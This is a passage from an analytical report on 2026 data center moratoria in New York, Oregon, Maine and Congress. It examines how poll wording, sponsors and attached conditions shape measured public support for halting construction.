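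The bill was already waiting for the governor's signature. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that her staff said an order was faster and that the bill raised complicated questions that needed more negotiation. Bill Conrad, a Democratic assemblyman who had voted for the bill, thought moving quickly might be sensible but also saw an attempt "to appease people". "Why wouldn't she just sign our bill?" he asked in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026).

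The order stops the Department of Environmental Conservation from processing applications for discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on the merits, from data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. Applications the department found complete before 14 July can proceed. So can permits that officials must grant to anyone who meets the written requirements, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Towns can still issue their own approvals. A large project that needs no discretionary state permit might therefore go ahead, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) cautions that the order is not a blanket ban.

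Hochul described the pause as lasting up to one year, but the order has no end date. It runs until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline. The order and the bill also differ in several other ways:

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| Length of the pause | One year | Until the state finishes its environmental study |
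| Exempt uses | Research at public institutions | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care |
| Electricity costs | Separate rates that cover the full cost of service | Regulators must consider ways to make data centers pay |
| Renewable energy | 90% from 2040 | No target |
| Host communities | Mandatory funding from developers | A state framework that towns can use in negotiations |

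The higher threshold gives developers a way to avoid the pause. Davis Polk told clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they could redesign them to stay below 50 megawatts. Assemblymember Anna Kelles argues in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that projects of this size can still have significant economic and environmental effects. She called the order a step in the right direction but wanted Hochul to sign the bill as well. Public Citizen also criticized the higher threshold and the missing renewable energy target.

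The lack of a binding rule on costs matters more for household bills. Regulators must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish a white paper with a proposal by 12 February 2027, but neither step changes anyone's rates. The state could finish its environmental study and resume issuing permits before it settles who pays for the grid, which is what supporters of a moratorium wanted to prevent. Hochul has promised that data centers will have to "bring their own power" or pay a premium. Her administration also suggested that host communities get $1 million in benefits for each megawatt, or $50 million from the smallest data center the order covers. These are still plans. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, and as of 23 November she had neither signed nor vetoed it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy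 warnings* (2026).

### Why Tech:NYC preferred the order

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed any moratorium. In June its president, Julie Samuels, urged Hochul to veto the bill. She said a blanket halt would slow investment and that the state's utility regulators were already making data centers pay their fair share, according to a New York Post article reposted in Awesome Capital's *NY set to pass one-year pause on data centers* (2026). WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that when Hochul signed the order in July, Samuels objected that "twelve months is far too long" and would push investment elsewhere.

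In the last weeks of the campaign, Samuels told WXXI News that the group supported Hochul's approach over the legislature's bill, and called it "a pretty moderate position". That preference is easy to understand, because Hochul's order covers fewer data centers than the bill and imposes no permanent requirements on rates, wages or renewable energy.

Both measures include a pause that could last about a year, so they differ mainly in their size limits and conditions, and the companies' trade group favored the weaker ones. This gives supporters of a moratorium a reason to doubt that the industry will welcome strict guardrails instead of a halt. The group's members might still accept some binding conditions, since Samuels agreed that data centers should pay for grid upgrades.

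### The national bill and how its freeze would end

The national bill goes much further than either New York measure. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 4214, in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez's version, H.R. 9442, formally reached the House on 24 June and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the Associated Press considered the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber.

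The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would bar companies from building or upgrading two kinds of data center. The first is any data center that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", whatever its power draw. The second is any data center above 20 megawatts, even one that does no AI work, that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. This definition is broader than the 20-megawatt threshold that news reports usually describe.

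Construction could resume only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies are in place to prevent job losses
- new or upgraded data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills
- they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject them
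- they receive no government subsidies
- they create union jobs with strong labor standards.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

The conditions on electricity bills and the environment address the same concerns as the two commitments in Semafor's poll. Shapiro's order includes community consent, and Abbott also wanted to end tax breaks. On these points, the two sides disagree less about what a data center should do than about whether the rules must come before construction and who enforces them. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would not lift the freeze based on a company's promise. Their standards are also stricter. A company could pay all of its own grid costs and still push up bills by competing for scarce power, and it could reduce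 its effect on a river without eliminating it.

The other conditions have little to do with where a data center is built or who pays for its power. The bill's stated purpose is to protect the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and its findings are mostly warnings from technology executives and researchers about lost jobs, surveillance and human extinction. People who support a moratorium because of those concerns have no reason to change their minds if a company offers to pay for a transmission line.

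### Maine and Oregon

In April, Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a bill for an 18-month moratorium, according to Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026). Mills, a Democrat, objected that it put jobs, tax revenue and economic revitalization at risk in communities that wanted a data center. *Assemblyman Gray Calls on the Governor to Veto A11560*, from the New York State Assembly, reports that the legislature let the veto stand. In it, a Republican critic of New York's bill urges Hochul to follow Mills's example.

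Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, endorsed a statewide moratorium at a rally outside the Capitol on 8 September 2026, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She said she had no authority to impose one herself, so she halted data center deals on state-owned land until July 2027. Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026) reports that the groups at the rally, including Food & Water Watch, wanted a three-year pause on all new data centers. In October, Kotek told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July. This would also stop most large projects on private land, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

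Kotek wanted time for her advisory committee to report and the legislature to act. On 3 December the committee recommended, among other things, that Oregon:

- ban non-disclosure agreements between companies and local governments
- keep data centers off the best farmland and at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and churches
- halve the length of property tax waivers
- require 100% clean energy.

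According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon governor's advisers recommend more regulations, smaller tax breaks for data centers* (2026), Kotek expects lawmakers to pass regulations within the first 60 days of the session that starts in January. If they do, Oregon will have rules several months before its pause ends. The outlet also reports that data centers already account for about a quarter of the state's energy use.

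### Whether a pause helps the people it is meant to protect

Holly Jean Buck, an associate professor at the University at Buffalo and a former Energy Department official, opposes a national moratorium from the left. In Heatmap's *Is the Left Making a 'Massive Strategic Blunder' on Data Centers?*, she worries that well-organized communities would push development into regions with weaker organizing and looser regulation. She also expects a moratorium to make computing more expensive, which would put AI out of reach for some people who could benefit. She doubts that the left-right coalition against data centers can agree on much beyond stopping them, since its members disagree about whether to cut carbon emissions.

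Buck accepts that some data centers have bad sites and bad agreements and should not go ahead. She also recognizes that many supporters use a national moratorium as a negotiating tactic to show the industry that it lacks public consent. This tactic is defensible if they know what terms they would accept. New York's bill suggests that some do, because lawmakers attached detailed rules on rates, energy and wages to the pause. But Democrats control New York's legislature, so its vote is weak evidence that a coalition with conservatives could agree on similar rules.

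The national bill partly addresses Buck's concern about weaker regions. Developers could not avoid it by moving to another state, and its ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws would make moving abroad harder. But the bill also strengthens her point about cost, because developers would have fewer places in the world to build.

### Whether projects simply move

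A statewide moratorium has no such protection. Ari Weitzman, managing editor of the newsletter Tangle, thinks Hochul's order will push companies into regions where water and power are scarcer than in New York. Amazon warned that Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment because of Kotek's permit freeze. Both were predictions, but a smaller case in Salem, Oregon, shows how developers can respond to a partial ban. After Kotek stopped a data center on state-owned land there in March, its developers submitted plans for one on private land just before the city council met to consider its own moratorium.

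Supporters reply that other states will follow. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch said in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause* that Hochul's order would put pressure on other legislatures and governors, and WXXI News reports that at least 15 more states were considering a ban or moratorium. If enough of them acted, developers would have fewer places to go. Until then, New York's pause has a limited effect on the industry. The New York-New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of operating data centers at the end of 2025, about one-seventeenth of Virginia's 11,275. A halt in Oregon matters more, because Portland is one of the larger markets.

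Strict guardrails could also drive developers to relocate. A developer that would leave New York to avoid a one-year delay might also leave Pennsylvania to avoid buying a third of its power from clean sources there. Companies that can wait may prefer a short pause followed by clear rules to years of bargaining with individual towns. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that statewide standards would stop one municipality from allowing what its neighbor forbids.

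### What a year's delay costs

Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, said the pause created a hostile atmosphere for business, could hold back AI and would end up costing New Yorkers. He also asked why the state needed more time: "What have you been doing for the last four years?" Most of the demand was new, which partly answers him. More than 8 of the nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests waiting to connect to New York's grid arrived in 2025. His question is harder to answer for the following year, when Hochul was still saying that siting was up to towns.

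Unions share his concern about jobs. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said the order "kills good-paying union jobs" and asked for guardrails instead. Whether the jobs disappear or only start later depends on whether developers wait. Scott Gray, the Republican assemblyman who urged Hochul to veto the bill, says grid studies, engineering and construction already take at least three years in New York. The order does not stop the grid studies, so a developer who completed them during the pause might lose less than a full year.

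Gray sees the same timetable as a reason not to pause if every project already faces years of review. He has proposed a bill that would let construction continue but require data centers to pay for their service and use closed-loop cooling. He also says the environmental report in the legislature's bill would add nearly two years of delay, but that bill allows permits to resume after one year even if the report is unfinished.

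Weitzman argues that the state's study will mostly repeat existing research and that New York already requires environmental reviews of individual projects. His colleague Will Kaback replied in the same edition of Tangle that the state can still approve a harmful project after such a review. Kaback expects a statewide study to give agencies a common standard for water, energy and emissions, which might speed up later permits.

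Some critics fear that the pause will never end. Weitzman quotes David Blackmon, a columnist for the conservative Daily Caller, who compares it to New York's halt on fracking, which began as a precaution and became a lasting ban. Hochul says she does not want a long-term ban or a series of one-year pauses. But Jones has said he hopes New York will extend the pause to nearly three years, and Hochul's order has no expiry date to prevent that. The legislature's bill would better address this concern, because lawmakers would have to vote again to keep the freeze beyond its first year.

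## How survey answers change when conditions are attached

Polls taken between March and October 2026 found support for halting data center construction ranging from 23% to 67%. Some of the spread comes from polling different people in different states and months, but more comes from differences in the questions. Support is usually high when voters can only accept or reject a halt, and much lower when they can choose strict rules instead.

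### Support for a halt with no alternative on offer

Seven pollsters described a halt and asked people what they thought of it. Some of the sponsors had an interest in the answer. Milltown Partners, whose results appear in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, advises AI companies. Friedman's *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* (2026) reports that the International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members run heavy equipment on construction sites, sponsored the New Jersey poll. Embold Research worked for Heatmap's research arm. VanderHart's *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (2026) reports that DHM Research paid for its own survey. The other three pollsters were two universities and a public broadcaster, whose results appear in Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters*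 (2026), WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) and NHPR's *Roughly two-thirds of Vermonters support a statewide ban on large data centers* (2026).

| Pollster | People asked | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairleigh Dickinson University | 805 registered voters in New Jersey, 20–28 March | A temporary halt until the state builds more power plants | 65% | 32% |
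| Milltown Partners | 6,872 registered voters nationwide, 10–20 May | A moratorium on building new data centers | 49% | 16% |
| Embold Research | 4,118 registered voters nationwide, 15–28 May | A nationwide halt to new construction | 55% to 66%, by party | 19% to 28%, by party |
| DHM Research | 600 registered voters in Oregon, 23–28 July | Temporarily blocking new AI data centers | 66% | Not reported |
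| Siena University | 811 likely voters in New York, 3–6 August | Whether the state's one-year moratorium was the right decision | 52% | 25% |
| Marquette University Law School | Registered voters, August | A one-year ban on building data centers | 67% | 33% |
| Vermont Public | Vermonters, results published in October | A statewide ban on large data centers | 64% | 20% |

These results are closer together than they look, because the pollsters differed in how many people they recorded as taking no side. In Milltown's survey, 27% neither supported nor opposed a moratorium and another 8% did not know. Marquette's two figures add up to 100%. Among people who took a side, support is 75% in Milltown's poll, 68% in Siena's and 67% in Marquette's.

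An unusually low result from March fits the same pattern. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 people, run through the polling company YouGov, in which 35% supported a national ban on data centers, 20% opposed one and 45% were not sure. Supporters therefore made up 64% of those with a view. In a Newsday/Siena poll of Long Island, 47% backed the pause that New York's legislature had passed, 19% thought it was bad for the state, and about a third were in the middle or gave no opinion. Few voters in these polls firmly opposed a halt, but many were undecided, and a company's promises might sway them.

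Support also comes from both parties. In Embold's survey, 66% of Democrats, 58% of independents and 55% of Republicans backed a national halt, and people were just as likely to back one in their own state. Small majorities of Republicans supported a halt in Oregon (51%) and in Marquette's poll (53%). In Vermont, where no developer was trying to build a large data center, 48% of Republicans supported one.

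About 10% of the people Clark and colleagues surveyed supported a national, state or county ban on data centers but also supported a proposed data center in their own county. The researchers conclude that these respondents did not understand what a ban would do. That is probably true of many of them, but someone could consistently support both if the ban allowed exceptions. Governor Janet Mills of Maine, for example, said she would have signed her state's moratorium if it had exempted one project, at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay.

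Siena's two New York polls are hard to compare because the pollster changed both the question and the kind of voter it interviewed. In June, Siena asked registered voters whether a one-year moratorium would be good for the state, and independents said it would by 40% to 24%, according to WSHU (2026). In August, after Governor Hochul had signed her order, Siena asked likely voters whether the moratorium was the right decision, and 51% of independents said yes. The order may have won some independents over, but the rise could also have come from the changes to the poll. Republicans were in favor by 40% to 27% both times.

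### Support when strict rules are the alternative

Four weeks before Siena's August poll, the polling firm Cygnal asked 600 likely New York voters what the state should require of data centers. The Empire Center for Public Policy, a think tank that promotes free-market policies, sponsored the survey. According to the Empire Center's *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026), 43% would make data centers build their own power sources instead of drawing on the grid. Another 16% would allow partial access to the grid if the companies invested in local upgrades, and 33% would not allow data centers under any circumstances. Among voters under 40, 57% opposed them under any circumstances.

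In July, only 33% of New York's likely voters wanted a permanent ban, but 52% supported the moratorium in August. These results are compatible, because a voter could oppose a permanent ban but want a one-year pause followed by a rule that data centers supply their own power. None of the answers that the Empire Center reports was a temporary pause, so voters who wanted one had to choose between conditions now and a permanent ban. The center's conclusion that New Yorkers prefer conditions to an outright prohibition is fair, but it does not show that they prefer conditions to a moratorium.

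Two national polls by Morning Consult differ even more. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports that in June, 45% said the country should stop building data centers to reduce electricity demand, while 38% said it should keep building them and increase the electricity supply. From 17 to 19 July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to choose between a moratorium and "clear rules". The moratorium got 23% and the rules got 57%, while 9% wanted neither and 12% were not sure. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in about a month, especially since other pollsters found large majorities for a halt in July and August. The more likely reason is that the July question gave people worried about data centers a second way to express that concern.

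Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) paid for the July poll, and the poll's wording favored the rules. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) described rules that would require transparency, community input, public benefit funding and protection from higher electric bills, while allowing "responsible data centers" to be built. The other choice was a moratorium that would halt "all new data centers", with no end date and no rules to take effect afterward. New York's bill, which combined a pause with permanent rules, would have fit neither answer.

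Americans for Responsible Innovation presented this result on a slide headed "Voters choose guardrails over moratoriums". That heading is accurate for the choice voters had, but the 57% who chose rules would not necessarily oppose a pause while a state writes them. The New York Times and Siena poll from September offered a similar contrast, and the share of its respondents who might accept a temporary ban is likewise at least the 38% who wanted a total one.

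How a sponsor groups the answers can matter as much as the choices offered. On another question in ARI's poll, 42% said data centers provide benefits but should follow stronger rules, 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, and 14% said communities should support construction. ARI added the 42% to the 29% and announced that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits. A company could just as accurately add the 42% to the 14% and announce that 56% of voters see benefits in data centers.

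Third Way, a center-left think tank, claimed more than its survey results support. In early March, it surveyed 1,000 registered voters with the firm Impact Research. Becker and Sagatelova (2026) write in *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?* that support for a national moratorium "doesn't extend far beyond the Beltway", meaning political Washington. But they report no question about whether voters supported one. They asked voters which policies would lower electricity prices, and 48% said a temporary ban would, while 61% said making technology companies cover their electricity costs would. A voter could doubt that a ban would cut bills and still want one because of water use, noise or AI itself.

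Third Way asked whether people supported new data centers, and the result was nearly tied. It found 43% in favor if clear rules ensured that communities were reimbursed for water and electricity, and 41% opposed because data centers would change the community, cause pollution and raise energy costs. The reimbursement condition is similar to the commitments in Semafor's poll. Becker and Sagatelova describe the question inconsistently, once as being about data centers in the respondent's state and once as being about data centers in the respondent's community, which makes the result harder to compare with other polls.

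### Conditions attached to the halt

Pollsters can attach conditions to a moratorium as well as to a data center. Fairleigh Dickinson asked New Jersey voters about a halt that would last only until the state had built more power plants. Insider NJ's *FDU Poll* reports that the university presented this as one of four ways to bring down energy prices, and the other three were to build different kinds of power plant. All four won majorities, as NJBIZ's *FDU Poll* (2026) also reports. Voters worried about their bills thus heard that a halt might lower them and that it would end once the plants were built. The poll's sponsor also represents workers who could help build the plants. The 65% result is good evidence of support for that policy but weaker evidence of support for a moratorium in general.

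In Texas, Cygnal interviewed 800 likely voters from 29 to 31 July. Brown's memo says voters want guardrails rather than a ban. He reports that 82% supported Governor Abbott's plan for data centers and 9% opposed it. But 75% also said the state should slow down until protections exist, and Republicans agreed by 64% to 27%. At least 57% of voters must therefore have both supported the plan and wanted to slow down until protections were in place.

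Support for bans and for rules also overlapped in New Jersey. Stockton University's *Stockton Poll* reports that most voters would support a local ban on data centers and 81% supported stricter environmental and energy efficiency standards for them, so at least three in ten must have supported both. Stockton University's *AI and Data Centers* (2026) dates the survey to late April, months before ARI asked voters to choose between rules and a moratorium.

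If Semafor's poll asked people whether they still wanted a moratorium after companies had committed to pay, some would have said no because their main demand had been met. If it had asked about a moratorium until those commitments became law, the same people might have said yes.

### How many opponents would accept a regulated data center

The best published evidence that rules can change opponents' answers comes from the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that studies and polls on AI. On 10 and 11 June, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for data centers in their own community. 57% chose not to allow any data centers when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific regulation, but only 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with "AI guardrails". Its *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the full wording.

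The option of allowing no data centers was worded the same both times, so only the alternative changed. The share who would allow data centers rose 26 points, from 21% to 47%, while the share who would keep them out fell 19 points and the share who were not sure fell 7. On net, about a third of the people who would keep out unregulated data centers would not keep out regulated ones.

These guardrails were rules for AI systems, such as safety requirements, security standards, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers, and did not address electricity bills, water or noise. The result shows that some opposition to local data centers depends on the conditions attached, but it does not show that paying for a power line would have the same effect.

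Whether the 19-point gap could be chance depends partly on who answered which question. Suppose the institute had split its sample at random, so that about 500 people answered each one. The margin of error on the difference would then be

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 500) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. The true gap would probably lie between 13 and 25 points.

This formula assumes simple random samples. The institute used online panels that people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the electorate. It published a margin of 4.2 points for the full sample, compared with 3.1 from the formula. Widening the margin on the gap in the same proportion gives about 8 points. The gap is still far too large to be explained by sampling chance alone.

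The AI Policy Institute probably did not split the sample for the data center questions. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mentions split samples for "several constructs" but does not say that data centers were one of them. Where only some respondents answered a question, the published results give their number, such as 823 for how people voted in 2024. They give no such number for the data center questions, so all 1,007 people apparently answered each one.

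If the same people answered both questions, sampling error is an even smaller concern, because an unrepresentative sample would affect both figures in much the same way. If 19% of respondents stopped choosing the ban when the alternative had guardrails, and nobody switched the other way, the simple margin of error on the gap would be only about 2.4 points.

The more serious problem is that earlier questions can shape later answers. In the published order, respondents chose first between no data centers and unregulated ones, then between unregulated and regulated ones, and finally between no data centers and regulated ones. By the last question they had already seen guardrails contrasted with no regulation, which may have made guardrails seem like the reasonable compromise. They had also answered earlier questions about bioweapons, losing control of AI and an "off switch" for powerful systems.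 Those questions could have made AI safety rules seem more valuable than they would to someone thinking about a nearby data center, but they could also have made some people want no data centers at all. Randomly splitting respondents between the questions, or randomizing the question order, would have shown how much this mattered.

The AI Policy Institute also overstated how many people accept regulated data centers. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says that a data center with guardrails draws "majority support", but the figure is 47%. It adds that more than 70% in each party would accept one, but that figure comes from a question where the only other choice was an unregulated data center. When people could also choose no data center, 54% of Republicans chose the regulated one, while Democrats split evenly between the regulated one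 and none, at 44% each.

### Conditions on cost, public review and local benefits

ARI's July poll was closer in subject to Semafor's. ARI asked voters to suppose that a proposed data center had to disclose its electricity use, pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure it needed, and go through a public community review. On those terms, 58% would let the project go ahead, 24% would stop it, and 18% were not sure.

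Even these figures do not show how many people changed their minds because of the requirements, since ARI did not publish results for the same question without them. Comparing the 58% with another poll's figure for an ordinary data center would mix the effect of the requirements with differences in wording, sample and date. The third requirement, a public review, might also lead to the project's rejection, so some of the 58% may have been endorsing the community's right to decide more than the data center itself.

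In Texas, Cygnal asked about building a data center nearby, describing first the commitments and then the benefits. With the commitments alone, 46% were in favor and 45% against. After the pollsters added jobs, school revenue and relief on bills, 55% were in favor and 34% against. These numbers support Brown's advice to politicians to combine commitments with benefits. But the package that won a majority included relief on bills and was more generous than the commitments in Semafor's report.

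The memo does not give the exact wording or the level of support before Cygnal mentioned commitments, so the effect of the commitments alone is unknown. Still, the result suggests that commitments may not be enough to win majority support for a nearby data center, even in a state where Republicans, who are generally friendlier to the industry, hold most of the power. The result is weaker evidence of how people view a statewide moratorium.

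Third Way's question and Cygnal's question about commitments alone both split respondents almost evenly. ARI's 58% is higher, but the project in its question would also have gone through a public review. None of the three surveys measured support for a statewide moratorium before and after companies made an offer, the comparison Chalfant's report describes. Their results make it plausible that such offers reduce support for a moratorium, but can't show by how much.

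### Approving of the rules and approving of the data center

People can support a rule for data centers without wanting any data centers. In Cygnal's Texas poll, 80% of those who said data centers were bad supported Abbott's plan, almost the same share as among all voters. They probably wanted to restrain an industry they disliked. In California, three in five likely voters supported legislation requiring certain safeguards for data centers, and 26% opposed it, according to TURN, a consumer group that wants developers to pay for their own infrastructure. Such a law could appeal both to people who want data centers built safely and to people who hope the rules will discourage construction.

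Pollsters also describe some rules in ways that make them hard to oppose. ARI asked whether data center companies should pay for the grid upgrades they need "rather than passing those costs on to residents", and 78% said yes. The alternative was for the respondents themselves to pay. ARI's Data Center Bill of Rights won 73% support, but the question mentioned no downsides, such as fewer projects or less tax revenue, so the result cannot show how much voters would give up for those rights.

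A survey by the Rainey Center, a policy group, has a different problem. It polled 1,010 registered voters online from 15 to 18 May. Respondents read favorable statements about data centers and said whether each one made them more or less supportive. According to the center's *Data Centers* (2026), 37% said they were more supportive after reading that modern data centers recycle their water, and 6% said they were less supportive. The center calls this a 31-point swing in support.

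People can become "more supportive" of data centers and still oppose them. The phrase covers opponents who now oppose them a little less as well as supporters who now like them more. In the same poll, 29% had a favorable view of data centers and 48% an unfavorable one. The 37% could include everyone who already had a favorable view, and the results do not show how many opponents, if any, changed sides. To measure that, the center would have had to ask for people's overall view again after they read the statement.

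The statements were also one-sided, whereas voters in a campaign would hear replies to them. One opened with the claim that people had spread "a lot of lies" about data centers and then offered "the truth". All eight arguments the center tested in favor of data centers had a positive effect by its measure, from 24 to 37 points, including the argument that data centers make it easy and cheap to stream television shows. Since even that argument seemed to work, the method may be measuring politeness toward whatever people have just read as well as real persuasion.

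Voters were less receptive when the Rainey Center gave them a reason on each side. It asked whether the country should make it easier to build data centers, even if local electricity demand rose, or put local concerns first, even if companies built more data centers overseas. Voters favored local concerns by 48% to 28%, a 20-point gap, up from 10 points in February.

### Promises that the question assumes companies will keep

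To answer a conditional question, people have to imagine that a company has met certain conditions. In ARI's poll, the project could go ahead only "if it meets those requirements". Someone who doubts that it ever would can still answer yes, because the condition is part of the question. The answer then measures what people would accept from a reliable company or a strict regulator, and may not predict how they would respond to a real offer.

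The Rainey Center's questions about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge show how much the description of a policy can matter. The center first told voters that President Trump's pledge was "requiring" technology companies to build their own power plants so that local electricity prices would not rise. With that description, 56% supported it and 14% opposed it. A later question explained that the pledge was voluntary and could not be legally enforced. Only 15% said that was sufficient, while 61% wanted Congress to turn the pledge into binding law.

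The 56% had therefore approved of something stronger than the pledge companies signed. The center did not ask whether they still supported the pledge once they knew it was voluntary, so the effect of the correction is unknown. If Semafor's respondents took "commit" to mean a binding requirement, their answers may overstate what a voluntary promise can achieve.

### Sponsors and the choices they offer

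Several sponsors found support for the policy they already favored: ARI for a Data Center Bill of Rights, the AI Policy Institute for AI safety rules, and the operating engineers' union for new power plants. This can happen without anyone distorting the results, because a sponsor chooses which options to test and may describe its own carefully while giving the rival option only a line. Even if voters sincerely prefer the sponsor's policy among those options, a poll with different options could produce a different winner.

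Results that are awkward for a sponsor deserve more trust, because the sponsor has no obvious reason to exaggerate them. Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* offers readers the messages "most likely to move public opinion", yet it reports that supporters of a moratorium outnumbered opponents by three to one. The Rainey Center wants data centers to expand, but it reported that few voters think a voluntary pledge is enough.

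Independent pollsters can also influence the answers. DHM Research asked Oregonians about a temporary block alongside nine other AI policies, including safety tests and a rule that companies tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Both were far more popular than the block. People who had just agreed to several restrictions may have found it easier to agree to another.

### How to test Semafor's finding

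The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia has used a design that could measure the effect of companies' commitments directly. In one of the studies in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), it assigned people at random to four groups, gave each group different information, and questioned them both before and after. It wanted to know which local investments people would prefer from developers. A pollster could use the same method for a statewide moratorium, with four groups who hear that companies will:

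- make no new commitments
- pay all the electricity and grid costs of their data centers
- reduce their data centers' effects on water, air and noise
- do both.

Everyone would then answer the same question about a moratorium of a stated length on data centers above a stated size. The results should include every answer, from strong support to strong opposition, including "not sure", so that readers could tell whether people had come to oppose the moratorium or only become less enthusiastic about it.

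Each group needs about 770 people for a margin of error of 5 points on the difference between two groups, or roughly 3,100 people for all four. If weighting widened the margins as much as it did in the AI Policy Institute's poll, the total would be closer to 5,700. A panel whose members were chosen at random, like the one used for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would also be better than one that people sign up for. But Annenberg's latest survey had 1,320 respondents, and dividing them into four groups would leave a margin of nearly 8 points on each comparison, too wide to detect a modest effect.

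Asking random groups different versions of a question can also correct assumptions about wording. In New Jersey, Stockton University found that opposition to a data center in people's own town was 13 points higher than opposition to data centers in the state. In September, the University of Maryland, Baltimore County put the two questions to separate groups of Maryland likely voters. WMAR's *Maryland voters see higher electric bills, other downsides from data centers* reports that 78% of one group opposed new data centers in the state and 77% of the other opposed one near their community. If the groups were random, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so a gap as large as New Jersey's is unlikely in Maryland. The two states may differ, but if Stockton asked the same people both questions, hearing them one after the other may have encouraged people to draw a distinction.

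The pollster should divide the groups that hear about a commitment again to test how firm it has to be, telling half of each group that it is voluntary and half that state law enforces it with fines. If support for the moratorium fell only among the second half, companies could not expect much from another voluntary pledge. Some respondents should also hear an opponent's reply, for example that a company could pay for its own power lines and still raise everyone's electricity prices.

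It would also help to offer a third choice, a pause that ends once the commitments are law. Many Texans seemed to want something like this in July, and it would separate people satisfied by a promise from those who want to see the rules first. Finally, the pollster should re-interview the same people a few weeks later without repeating the commitments. If the commitments change answers for only a few minutes, they will not help a company when a legislature votes on a moratorium months later.

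## What opponents object to and whether they trust company promises

The two commitments in Semafor's poll concern electricity costs and local environmental damage. They should change the most minds if these are people's main objections to data centers and people believe the companies will keep their promises.

### How much electricity bills matter

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in June 2026, 77% said they were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive (Reuters, 2026). Only 57% said they would oppose a data center in their community, so at least a fifth of respondents worried about prices without opposing one. Two-thirds of Democrats opposed a local data center, compared with half of Republicans. Worry about prices was about equally common in both parties, so something else must explain that gap.

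The trend over time suggests that electricity bills play a larger role in opposition. In *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, Thubron (2026) reports that 53% of people in Heatmap's May survey blamed data centers for rising electricity costs, up from 28% nine months earlier. Opposition to a nearby data center rose by a similar amount over the same period. Bills may have caused the rise in opposition, but news coverage could have increased both blame and opposition. People who already opposed data centers may also have become quicker to blame them.

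Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, used a Harvard/MIT poll to try to separate concern about electricity bills from other concerns about data centers. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about their support for a nearby data center and how they thought a large local one would affect quality of life, jobs, economic growth, pollution and electricity prices. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in April 2026, reports that 66% expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 8% expected it to lower them.

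People who expected lower prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data center than people who expected higher ones. When Ansolabehere accounted for the other four beliefs, that relationship weakened by about half. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. An earlier account, Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*, described it as twice as important as electricity prices.

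These figures give a rough estimate of how much a promise about bills could raise support. Suppose price expectations cause the entire remaining difference of about 18 points. If the 66% who expected higher prices instead expected lower ones, support would rise by about 12 points (0.66 × 18). But a company that promises to pay its own electricity costs is promising only not to raise other people's prices, so the gain should be smaller. The estimate also concerns support for a local data center, which may not change along with opposition to a statewide moratorium.

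Ansolabehere's method may understate the importance of bills, though. People's judgments about quality of life can include what they pay for electricity. Someone who thinks higher bills would make their town a worse place to live would probably also give a negative answer about quality of life, and the analysis would then count part of the effect of bills as an effect of quality of life. People who dislike data centers for some other reason may also say that one would make life worse. The poll is good evidence that people consider more than their bills, but weaker evidence that noise or traffic matters more to them than bills do.

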